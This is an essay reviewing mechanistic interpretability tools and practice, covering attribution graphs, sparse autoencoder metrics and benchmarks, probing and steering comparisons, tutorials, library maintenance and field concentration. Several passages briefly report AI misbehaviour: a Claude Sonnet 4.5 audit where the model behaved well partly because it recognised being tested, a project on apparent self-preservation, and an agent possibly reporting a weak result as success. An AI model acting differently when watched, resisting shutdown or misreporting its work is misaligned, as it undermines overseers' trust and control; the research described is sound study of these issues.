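In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that used features to trace how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces an answer. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison (2025) highlights an example in which the same prompt in three languages used similar circuits. Outsiders couldn't run the method on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. On 29 May, Anthropic released a library for using the method on open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the work with Decode Research, the organisation behind SAELens and Neuronpedia.

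The library produces an attribution graph, which shows how features contributed to one another and to the output on one prompt. It replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders and adds back each transcoder's error, so the result still matches the original model on that prompt. It also holds the attention patterns and the division in layer normalisation at their values on that prompt. The connections between features are then linear, so the input to any feature splits exactly into contributions from earlier features, transcoder errors and the prompt's tokens. The library works back from the predicted token and removes the connections that contribute little.

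Because an attribution graph needs only one prompt, researchers can use it to answer a question that activation patching leaves unanswered. In the Angela Merkel and Joe Biden example, patching can't find the components that determine the answer should be a country, but they could appear in a graph for the Merkel prompt alone. Researchers also don't have to guess in advance which features matter.

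Lin announced in June 2025 that visitors to Neuronpedia could generate graphs on the site, so anyone with a web browser could investigate a question that had recently required access to Anthropic's models. The approach quickly spread to other fields. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applied it to models of biological cells, and *DifFRACT* (2026) adapted it to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. The older approach to circuits has also become easier to run, since *CircuitKIT* (2026) puts thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms in one library that people can use on their own data without writing code for each new task.

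Attribution graphs still leave much of the computation unexplained. A basic graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens, because the attention patterns are fixed. The 2026 update by Lin, Chanin and Hanna added attention to the site's tracing tools. The graphs also include transcoder errors, which nobody can interpret. Anthropic writes that the graphs only "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took. Each graph covers one prompt, and in *DifFRACT* it covers only a single feature at one position and one denoising step. Explaining a whole image or a 300-token answer would require many graphs and some way to combine them.

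Another problem, McDougall and colleagues warn, is that a model can spread one feature across several layers, so dictionaries trained on each layer separately give an incomplete picture. A cross-layer transcoder, the kind Anthropic used, handles this by letting a feature read from one layer and contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Its size grows quickly with the number of layers, because it needs a separate set of decoder weights for every such pair of layers. For the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, that means 78 sets, compared with 12 for ordinary transcoders. Google DeepMind therefore released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger ones, it released crosscoders, which learn features shared between layers, but these cover just four layers of each model.

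## How built-in metrics defined progress on sparse autoencoders

SAELens automatically plots an SAE's reconstruction error and number of active features during training. Researchers mostly used scores like these to show that a new kind of SAE was better than the last one. The scores are easily computed proxies for usefulness, and Karvonen and colleagues describe their practical relevance as unclear. From 2025 on, several groups tested SAEs on practical tasks, where they often did worse than much simpler methods.

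### What the scores measure

L0 is the average number of features active per token. It measures how many features a researcher would have to look up to account for one activation, but not whether those features mean anything. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could keep a separate feature for each activation, like a lookup table. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one feature active at a time, but nobody would learn anything from it.

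Researchers often convert reconstruction error into a share of variance explained. If the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 100, and the average squared error is 20, the SAE explains 80% of the variance. This metric gives equal weight to errors in every part of the activation, although some large parts may have no effect on the model's output and a small one may have a large effect.

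Loss recovered takes the model's own use of the activation into account. The researcher replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, lets the model continue, and measures its average error in predicting the next token (its loss):

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the loss of the original model, H* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss when the activation is set to zero. Suppose these are 3.0, 3.3 and 10.0. The score is then (3.3 − 10) / (3.0 − 10), or 0.96, even though a 0.3 rise in loss means that the model typically gives the right token about 26% less probability than before. The score is high because zeroing a whole activation does so much damage that almost any reconstruction is better. It is also an average over ordinary text, so an SAE could miss everything related to a rare behaviour, such as deception, and barely lower its score.

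Automated scoring uses a language model to test whether a person could understand a feature. The language model reads passages that activate the feature and writes a description. It then uses the description to guess which passages in a new set also activate the feature, and the score is the accuracy of its guesses. A high score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but the score doesn't measure how the feature affects the output of the model being studied.

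An average over many features can also mislead. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that picking features at random does not penalise an SAE for having vague features that are active very often. Suppose 990 of an SAE's 1,000 features are clear, score 0.9 and are each active on one token in 1,000. The other 10 are vague, score 0.55 and are each active on half of all tokens. The plain average is about 0.90. But about five of the six features active on a typical token are vague, and weighting each feature by how often it is active lowers the average to about 0.61.

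An SAE usually reconstructs its input more accurately if it can use more features at once, so researchers compare the reconstruction errors of SAEs with similar numbers of active features. Karvonen and colleagues write that this trade-off between sparsity and accuracy "has dominated recent SAE development", and that results on interpretability were often secondary or inconclusive.

### How a worse feature can improve the score

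Suppose an SAE has one feature for mammals and another for pigs. Both should be active on the word "pig". The SAE can add the mammal direction to the pig feature and keep the mammal feature off whenever the text is about pigs. The reconstruction is just as good with one active feature instead of two, so the training loss improves. But the mammal feature now stands for all mammals except pigs, and a researcher who uses it to study how the model represents mammals will get a misleading answer.

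Chanin, one of the maintainers of SAELens, and his colleagues described this problem in 2024 as feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on 95% of words starting with S but fails on an arbitrary 5%. Neither L0 nor reconstruction error can reveal this, because absorption improves the SAE's score.

### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to measure what these scores miss. Two of its eight tests are loss recovered and automated scoring. The other six start from a concept that the researchers already know, and check:

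- whether one feature, or a few, can classify texts by a concept such as sentiment
- whether the main features for a word's first letter miss some of the words that start with it
- whether changing some features can make the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as its language
- whether suppressing features makes the model worse at hazardous biology questions and leaves its other knowledge intact
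- whether removing a few features stops a classifier for people's professions from relying on gender
- whether removing the features for one category harms only the classifier for that category

SAEBench trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of seven designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of the much smaller Pythia-160M. Each SAE had between 4,000 and 65,000 features, with between 20 and 1,000 active at once.

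The traditional scores and the eight tests differed most clearly on Matryoshka SAEs, in which small groups of features must reconstruct the activation both on their own and together with the rest of the dictionary. This makes it harder for the SAE to give up a general feature like "mammal" in favour of narrow ones. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on the traditional scores, so a researcher who compared designs by reconstruction error alone would have rejected them. Yet they separated concepts best and led on five of the eight tests, at least when between 40 and 200 features were active, and their advantage grew with dictionary size.

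SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, so a high score doesn't mean an SAE is the right tool for a task. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tests, which they kept to cover a wide range of abilities.

### Probes against SAE features

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAE features help researchers train probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. For the SAE probes, they trained a simple classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard methods applied directly to the activations of Gemma 2 9B, including logistic regression, decision trees and a small neural network.

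Kantamneni and colleagues compared methods the way a working researcher would choose among them, by picking the one that does best on validation data and then testing it on new data. They ran this procedure with only the baselines available, then again with SAE probes added. Under normal conditions, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average result on new data.

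The researchers expected SAEs to help more when data was poor, because a probe built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. So they cut the training examples to as few as two, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. They also tested the probes on altered data, for example with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. SAE probes gave no consistent benefit in any of these tests, and they often performed worse on the altered data than logistic regression.

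*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by Kantamneni and Engels, describes how easily they could have concluded that SAE probes beat the baselines. At first, SAEs seemed to win on some very noisy tasks, but only because Kantamneni and Engels had compared the best results on the test data, which a real user wouldn't have when choosing a method. In another experiment, they took each feature's highest value across the text instead of its value at the last token, which raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once they gave the baseline access to the whole text as well. They write that they had wanted SAEs to win, which makes their negative result more convincing.

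They also tested whether newer SAE designs improved probing over older ones. The newer designs had lower reconstruction error for the same number of active features, but any improvement in probing was marginal and not statistically significant. This is direct evidence that progress on the built-in scores didn't carry over to a practical task.

A commenter on the post objected that even a perfect SAE might do worse than the baselines, because Kantamneni and colleagues used the same layer for every task and the model may not represent the relevant concept as a single feature at that layer. A baseline can make up for this by combining hundreds of weakly related signals, but a probe limited to 16 features can't. One person replied that testing several layers would be fairer but doubted that it would change much. They also agreed that the results matter little to someone who only wants to use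 SAEs to find unknown features. The study therefore provides strong evidence about probing but only weak evidence about how useful SAEs are for exploration.

Smith and colleagues got a similar result on a task closer to AI safety, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by tricks that the probes had not seen in training. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, while a probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

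They then trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. This probe was also significantly worse on the new prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. That information was in the reconstruction error, but the size of the error doesn't show that it was there.

### Steering and the quality of published labels

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested SAEs on steering, which means changing a model's activations to change what it writes. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and tried to make the models bring each concept into their answers. A language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

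score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer that gets 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and one that gets 0 on any criterion scores 0. A method therefore can't do well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" over and over.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The detection scores below give the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

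| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with its published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Difference in means needs no trained dictionary. The researcher averages the activations for texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average for texts that don't. The result is a steering vector, which she adds to the model's activations. The method beat the SAEs on both tasks, although the concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of the SAEs' own features, which should have favoured the SAEs.

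Wu and colleagues partly blame the descriptions of SAE features, which tend to be about particular words rather than broader ideas. Their detection results support this. When they ignored the descriptions and chose the feature that best separated the labelled examples, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But features chosen this way were no better for steering, so poor descriptions can't be the whole explanation.

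In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* was unfair to SAEs. They labelled features themselves, using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with its topics. If a feature was active on most posts tagged "baseball" and on few others, they labelled it "baseball". They removed rare tags and features with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B. On several forums, the scores were close to the *AxBench* result for LoRA on that model, about 0.6, but still lower than the scores for prompting.

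This is a real improvement, but the comparison with LoRA is weak. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA scores from *AxBench*, which used different concepts. Prompting did better on their concepts than on those in *AxBench*, perhaps because the labels were simpler, and LoRA might have done better too. They also kept only concepts they had found a good feature for, whereas Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts in advance. Someone who wants to steer a model towards a particular concept can't drop it if the SAE has no feature for it.

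Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each feature and write that the original test, *AxBench*, used one strength for all of them. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept, so the way it was chosen probably doesn't explain the difference in results.

In another comparison, Jørgensen and Hansen restored the original Neuronpedia labels to the features their method had selected, and these features still steered better than randomly chosen ones. So the published dictionaries contain some features that work well for steering, but their automated labels are a poor guide to which ones. Researchers who rely on those labels may underestimate SAEs.

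### SAEs trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual scores differ between trained models and models that have learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of similar magnitude. They then trained SAEs on both the original and the randomized models, picked 100 features from each SAE and scored automatic descriptions of those features.

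In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, though in the smallest models the trained version scored noticeably higher. Reconstruction scores for the two versions were often similar. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise for every token, and the description scores fell to about the level of guessing. The scoring method can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but it had trouble distinguishing between what a model has learned and patterns already present in the text. Loss recovered is not useful for this comparison, because a random model's loss is very high with or without the SAE.

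Other interpretability researchers replied that the result reflects the scoring method more than it reflects SAEs. A random network still gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can learn a feature for the word "file" even if the network has learned nothing. Such a feature is very easy to describe, and a language model can predict almost perfectly when it will be active. The average score is then high even if no feature represents anything more abstract than a word.

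The data in the study fit this reply. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few. So the SAEs learned different things from the two kinds of model, but the standard scores did not show the difference. Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores are useful but insufficient, and they recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those from a random model. The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title makes a narrower claim about the metrics.

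### Google DeepMind's account of its own work

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has described how the built-in scores affected its own research. In an early progress update, the team's two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team writes that it spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thinks its progress was much slower than it could have been, because it judged its work by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity.

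The team had hoped that SAEs would turn any activation into something a person could read. It writes that it learned little about this in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that drew many researchers to SAEs. It found designs with lower error, but it couldn't say what a lower error meant, or how low the error had to be for SAEs to be good enough for a particular use.

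The Google DeepMind researchers say they learned far more from proxy tasks, concrete tasks with a checkable result that stand in for the final research goal. They had predicted that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but the harmful-request experiment showed that this was mostly wrong. In 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that the team was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They advised those who continued to put much less effort into improving the trade-off curve and more into understanding why SAEs fail at practical tasks.

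The team still recommends SAEs for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, such as models' internal representations of which people and places they know facts about. Smith and colleagues also used SAE features to notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with a bracket. The researchers think they could have found this difference without SAEs given more time. Kantamneni and Engels similarly matched their SAE-based discoveries with simpler methods, but found the work considerably easier with SAEs because tools like Neuronpedia already existed. Some of the practical advantage of SAEs may therefore come from the software around them.

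When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team thinks that a purpose-built dataset usually works better than an SAE. In its example, an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers found that the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When they subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

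These judgements are not fully independent, because Nanda co-authored SAEBench, the probing study and the harmful-request post. But *AxBench*, from a separate group at Stanford, also found that SAEs performed worse than simple baselines. The negative results also came largely from people who had built SAEs or taught others to use them, and who had little reason to want SAEs to fail.

### Why a free score becomes the target

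Researchers can compare two SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity using numbers that the training code has already produced. A practical test takes much more work. For the baselines alone, Kantamneni and colleagues tried 10 settings of each of five methods on 113 datasets, and they also had to rule out several promising results that turned out to be false. A researcher with a new SAE design and a deadline can produce a convincing graph from her training logs in an afternoon. Other researchers have published the same graph for their designs, so hers is easy to compare, and she has little reason to run a practical test that her design might fail.

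SAEs are trained to optimise reconstruction error and sparsity, so any training code, not just SAELens, has to compute both in some form. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs with a different library, dictionary_learning, but they also came to rely on these scores, as did DeepMind's researchers. SAELens probably made this reliance more common by giving newcomers to SAEs a dashboard that showed these numbers first.

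SAEBench could become a target in the same way. It runs all its tests from a single script, takes an hour or two per SAE, and shows results for hundreds of SAEs on Neuronpedia. Its absorption test uses only the first letters of words, so a researcher could tune an SAE until it passed and still have a mammal feature that doesn't activate on pigs. Google DeepMind similarly warns about proxy tasks. A lie detector that only catches a model when it openly writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss any model that lies more carefully.

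## How courses, problem lists and maintainers pass on a method

Many people first use an interpretability library in a tutorial, which also shows them what an experiment in the field looks like. Those who maintain TransformerLens, those who write exercises for it and those who suggest first projects all direct newcomers to one another's material, so a beginner can meet the same few methods at every step.

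### The path for newcomers

In TransformerLens' *Getting Started*, Nanda tells beginners to start with the main demo, then look at his notebook on the John and Mary task or watch a recording of him doing research, and then choose something from his list of open problems. His *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* shortens these steps for a weekend hackathon. He tells participants to skim the demo, copy it into an online notebook with a free GPU and pick a problem they like, without spending time on technical setup.

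The TransformerLens project page lists two key tutorials, the demo and one from ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a training programme that publishes its exercises free online. Callum McDougall wrote ARENA's interpretability exercises in TransformerLens, with solutions. Nanda recommends three sets. In the first, students build GPT-2 from scratch. In the second, they learn the library by looking for induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In the third, they replicate the John and Mary circuit using activation patching, path patching and direct logit attribution, which measures how much each component adds to a token's score.

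Other courses reuse these exercises. BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, has a unit called *Transformers and Mechanistic Interpretability* in which the introduction to TransformerLens is core material and the John and Mary replication, the library's standard example, is optional.

TransformerLens users also share a Slack workspace, where the developers invite them to show their projects and discuss new uses for the library. Members gave feedback there on a spreadsheet version of Nanda's problem list. Someone stuck on an exercise can therefore get help from people who already use the library, which is a good reason to choose it even when other software might suit her question better.

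### What the exercises teach

Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026) lists the twelve sets in ARENA's interpretability chapter as of August 2026. Three have SAEs in their titles, and one covers the John and Mary task. Three others cover small models that do one narrow thing, such as checking whether brackets balance, adding numbers in modular arithmetic or playing Othello. The chapter also has sets on linear probes, on steering, and on activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

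ARENA already had exercises on the John and Mary task and on SAEs when *New ARENA material* announced eight new sets, including the one on linear probes. For some time, students had a full set on SAEs but no separate set on probes, which are older and simpler and later beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests.

ARENA has also moved well beyond patching and SAEs. Its new exercise sets cover models that reason at length before answering, the personas that models adopt, and agents that test other models for bad behaviour. Three of the five sets in the new alignment science chapter draw directly on material from Anthropic's alignment blog. The course changes with the field, but its writers can only create a replication exercise after someone has published a result worth replicating.

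### The 200 problems

Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published at the end of 2022, gave newcomers a large supply of possible projects. Its nine topics include image models, reinforcement learning and how models change during training, so it is broader than the library. It has problems on superposition, the idea behind SAEs, but it predates the surge of interest in SAEs that followed Anthropic's 2023 paper and can't be what made them popular.

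Jay Bailey then put the problems in a spreadsheet. *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* explains that he wanted to let people sort them by difficulty, find collaborators and avoid repeating each other's work. In the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, each problem has a rating from A (easiest) to D, with space for finished work and the names of people working on it.

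The part on circuits in real language models has 38 problems, and 11 of them extend the John and Mary study. The only three with a plain A rating are all among those 11. One is to check whether the same circuit appears in some retrained copies of GPT-2, and according to its note, people should be able to copy the original researchers' code almost exactly. The obvious choice for a beginner who wanted an easy circuit problem was therefore to do more work on the one circuit that already had code.

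Nanda suggested studying behaviours that are close to an algorithm, with a one-token answer and a natural wrong answer to compare it with. These are almost exactly the conditions that activation patching needs. He also wrote that the real goal was less cherry-picked problems, and that newcomers should learn on easy ones first. That is reasonable teaching advice, but a newcomer who followed it chose her first question partly because the method could answer it.

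The spreadsheet gives some idea of which problems people took up. Seven beginner problems ask for a small model trained on a simple task, such as sorting a list, and six have a link to some work or the name of someone interested. The 23 problems on small general-purpose language models have one name in total and no finished work. Most of those problems are rated harder, which may explain much of the difference. The spreadsheet depends on people reporting what they did, so it probably misses a lot.

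### Does the idea of a standardised package fit?

The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied how cancer research in the 1980s turned towards oncogenes, which are genes that can help cause cancer. She argued that laboratories had adopted a standardised package, a theory bundled with techniques that others could learn and use. The theory was that changes in normal genes cause cancer, and the techniques were recombinant DNA methods, which let researchers isolate and copy genes. The theory gave laboratories something to look for, and the techniques let them look for it in projects they could finish.

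SAEs fit this description well, with the superposition hypothesis as the theory. Accepting the hypothesis gives researchers a reason to train SAEs, and using SAEs gives them a reason to accept it. ARENA teaches the two together. According to *Intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders*, ARENA's exercises had grown by October 2024 into one set on the theory of superposition and a much larger set on SAEs, which also includes a shorter version of the theory. Published dictionaries are the materials, which researchers share much as laboratories share samples.

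Activation patching fits less well. It comes with the assumption that a model carries out a behaviour using a limited set of components, but a researcher can patch a model without believing this. The techniques are also less standardised than they look, as Miller and colleagues showed by comparing seven papers. Newcomers shared a worked example more than a fixed procedure.

University laboratories, funding agencies and biotechnology companies took up the oncogene package, while most people who share interpretability tools belong to one small community. SAEs and transcoders have begun to spread further, for example to models of biological cells. Fujimura's idea explains how a theory and a technique can travel together, but not whether either is right, since many laboratories can adopt a package either because it works or because it is easy to adopt.

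### What newcomers hear now

Nanda's advice has changed. In September 2025, he still told newcomers to do the ARENA exercises, and he listed activation patching, linear probes and SAEs among the essential techniques. But he described several earlier lines of work as fads, including the study of small models trained on algorithmic tasks, the search for circuits made of heads and layers, and small improvements to SAEs. The first two were large parts of his 2022 list.

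He objected that the circuit work often led nowhere. Once researchers had found the components responsible for a behaviour, they had no obvious next step, because a head or a layer often had no clear meaning of its own. He still thought patching was useful. He told beginners not to worry about novelty in their first practice projects, and he recommended starting many investigations by talking to the model. One project he supervised, on apparent self-preservation in advanced models, started that way and never needed anything more complicated.

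The TransformerLens project page still links to the 200 problems in 2026. A beginner who follows that link but misses the newer advice from Nanda, who wrote the list, could spend weeks on a kind of project that Nanda no longer recommends. He notes that people catching up on older papers may not realise the field has moved on.

Bau Lab, which develops NNsight, starts its course with how to choose a research question. *Finding a Good Research Question* borrows a checklist from clinical medicine, in which a good question is feasible, interesting, novel, ethical and relevant. The course puts machine learning students in teams with doctoral students from other fields, on the theory that a lawyer knows better than a programmer what legal reasoning requires. It treats sentiment classification and subject-verb agreement, both common in earlier circuit research, as no longer novel.

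Tools affect the choice of question again at the next step. Students check that a leading commercial model shows the behaviour, then find the smallest open model that also shows it. They spend a few hours on probes, patching and attention patterns, looking for "signs of life". If they find nothing, they may have the wrong tools or the wrong hypothesis, or current methods may be unable to interpret the behaviour. A student with one term to finish a project will probably drop the question in any of these cases. She will still know what she wanted to find out and why she gave up, whereas a student who began with a patching tutorial may never have considered the question.

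### Who keeps the code running

Courses and problem lists are useful only while the code in them works, and TransformerLens has depended on very few people to keep it working. After Nanda and Bloom, Bryce Meyer ran the project until he needed to step back. Larson, a software engineer who had worked with Meyer in a previous job, took over as primary maintainer in February 2026. He had spent ten years developing business software and other tools, and had started contributing to the library only the previous autumn.

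The sums involved are small. In 2025, Meyer asked for money on Manifund to build the wrapper that became version 3. He wanted $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal of $30,000 would have kept him managing the library for the rest of the year. Nanda, who had suggested that he apply, funded the two months and disclosed that he had created the library and that several of his projects would benefit, though not financially. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year.

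A supporter of the application, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. McDougall wrote that it had been "invaluable" in creating ARENA. So one person's salary for a few months affected hundreds of projects and the field's main course. Without the money, many researchers would probably have moved to NNsight or pyvene, but someone would have had to rewrite the exercises first.

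The maintainers have so little time that they rely on users to tell them what to work on. Larson writes that his priorities for the months after the release will shift with user feedback, and he planned a permanent survey to collect it. When he removed several loading options, he asked anyone who needed them to describe their use case. The developers also note that they may extend their main tests to state-space models if a user asks. This policy keeps the library useful to its current users. But someone who left because the library didn't suit her question is much less likely to fill in the survey, and a newcomer trained on the John and Mary task will mostly ask for what that task needs.

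Larson also asks people to report anything that worked in version 2 and fails in version 3 as a bug. This protects old tutorials and the experiments they teach. The protection is temporary, because he intends to remove the old way of loading models in the next major version and may remove the old hook-point names too. Course writers will then have to rewrite older exercises or tell students to install an outdated version. They could use the rewrite to reconsider which experiments to teach, but the quickest way to do it is to keep the experiments and change the commands.

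### Instructions for AI agents

Beginners now also learn from language models, and researchers use them to write code. Nanda's 2025 advice includes a folder of files about interpretability to paste into a chatbot, with a default file for people who don't know which one they need. AI agents can also load skills, which are files of instructions for particular kinds of tasks.

Nous Research's *Saelens*, written by Orchestra Research, is an optional skill for an agent called Hermes. It describes SAELens as the primary library for training and analysing SAEs, and gives working code for loading an SAE, training one and steering with its features. The examples use Bloom's SAEs and the residual stream entering layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. If a user asks the agent to "find some interpretable features" without naming a model, its easiest option is to run that code.

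The training example uses the legacy ReLU design and the same 128-token passages as Bloom's early SAEs, which reconstructed longer texts poorly. Both examples load the model through the older TransformerLens command, and the skill doesn't warn that the default weight processing can break an SAE. Someone updated the file for version 6 of SAELens, but nobody has a reason to check outdated settings because they run normally, whereas an outdated command eventually causes an error that the agent can fix.

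The skill also gives numerical targets, including 50 to 200 active features per token, at least 90% of variance explained, and a loss-recovered score of 80% to 95%. If a model's loss is 3.0 normally and 10.0 with the activation set to zero, an SAE that scores 80% raises the loss to 4.4, and the model typically gives the right next token a quarter of its former probability. An agent could report this as a success because it meets the target. The checklists don't include comparisons with a simple probe or a randomly initialised model, although such comparisons exposed the weaknesses of these scores.

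The skill does direct agents to other libraries for some jobs, such as pyvene or TransformerLens for causal experiments. A user can also tell an agent which method to use, and an agent can read the current documentation. How often agents follow this file is unknown. A student who copies an old setting may later take a course, read a critical paper or ask on Slack, but an agent that loads the same file for each new task will start from the same settings.

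## Whether the libraries caused the concentration

To judge whether the libraries narrowed interpretability research to activation patching and SAEs, we first need to know how far it has narrowed. There is surprisingly little data on this.

### How concentrated the field is

No published count appears to give the share of interpretability papers that use each method or library. Several surveys classify large numbers of papers, but they selected those papers partly by method. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) reviews 138 studies of SAEs and excludes other research. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) comes closer to such a count, with a table that records which part of the model each paper examines and which method it uses. But it searched for terms such as "Sparse Autoencoder", "Neuron" and "Circuit", so a paper on probes that used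 none of those words was less likely to be included. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) lists circuit analysis, SAEs, transcoders and steering vectors among its inclusion criteria.

Searching for the name of the field doesn't work well either. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) tried to chart the growth of mechanistic interpretability this way, but most of the papers in the results were about mechanistic explanations in medicine, such as a study of the brain cancer glioblastoma. Such a search also misses papers that examine the inside of a network without calling the work mechanistic.

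Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of a catalogue of AI safety research, counts 2025 papers by research agenda. It lists 44 under sparse coding, its term for work on SAEs and similar methods. Data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to particular training examples, has 12. Model diffing, which looks for what fine-tuning changed, has 9. Causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, has 3. These are only some of the agendas listed, so the counts don't give shares of the total. The catalogue also covers only safety research and probably misses much of the work by linguists and other university researchers on the same models.

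The same catalogue estimates, in Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people work full-time on sparse coding. Their share of the field depends on who counts as being in it. Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that the field had a couple of hundred people, which would put the share at a quarter to a half. But a workshop at a major conference in 2025 attracted over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. Measured against that number, the share is between 8% and 17%, although many attendees probably don't do this research full-time.

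The best evidence against a monoculture comes from a review that chose its papers by topic. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) looked for every paper on what transformer language models know about grammar and found 337 that appeared by July 2025. They classed 140 as mechanistic, and these used more than 80 different methods. Even in the mechanistic papers, the two most common approaches were probing and testing the model's outputs. Only 19% of studies used methods that intervene on the model, such as activation patching, so the share using activation patching can't be higher than 19%.

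Grammar research is concentrated in other ways. BERT, a Google model from 2018, accounts for 30% of the results that Graichen and colleagues collected, and 69% of the papers cover only English. Graichen and colleagues attribute BERT's dominance largely to its early availability and good performance. They also found that researchers had mostly studied the parts of grammar that existing language-processing tools make easy to test. So even without TransformerLens, a field can concentrate on what is easy to study. If patching and SAEs do dominate, they probably do so mainly in research motivated by AI safety.

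Download counts are a poor substitute for counting papers. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword* page listed 16,800 monthly downloads for SAELens, about 87 times the 194 for dictionary_learning, the library that Karvonen and colleagues used to train the SAEs in SAEBench. But SAELens had 313 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, and dictionary_learning had 253. The packaged version of dictionary_learning was only two months old, and the download figure leaves out anyone who copied the code directly from GitHub. At about the same time, pyvene had 2,079 monthly downloads, an eighth as many as SAELens, but according to Ecosyste.ms it had 732 stars, more than twice as many.

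The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls download counts highly inaccurate. For example, the standard installer keeps copies of packages it has already fetched, so a person who installs a library ten times may count once. The counts for the two main libraries also overlap, because installing SAELens also installs TransformerLens. DepScope's *transformer_lens* entry gave 19,775 downloads a week in April 2026, and SAELens had 18,241 a week two weeks later, so as few as about 1,500 of TransformerLens's weekly downloads may have come from people who wanted that library itself. The true number is probably much higher, but it can't be determined from the published figures.

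A useful count would choose papers by topic, as Graichen and colleagues did, but cover the whole field. Researchers could take every paper at a few major conferences since 2020 that reads or changes a language model's activations, draw a random sample from each year, and record the main method, the model and the libraries that the paper's code imports. They could then measure concentration by adding up the squares of the methods' shares:

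H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

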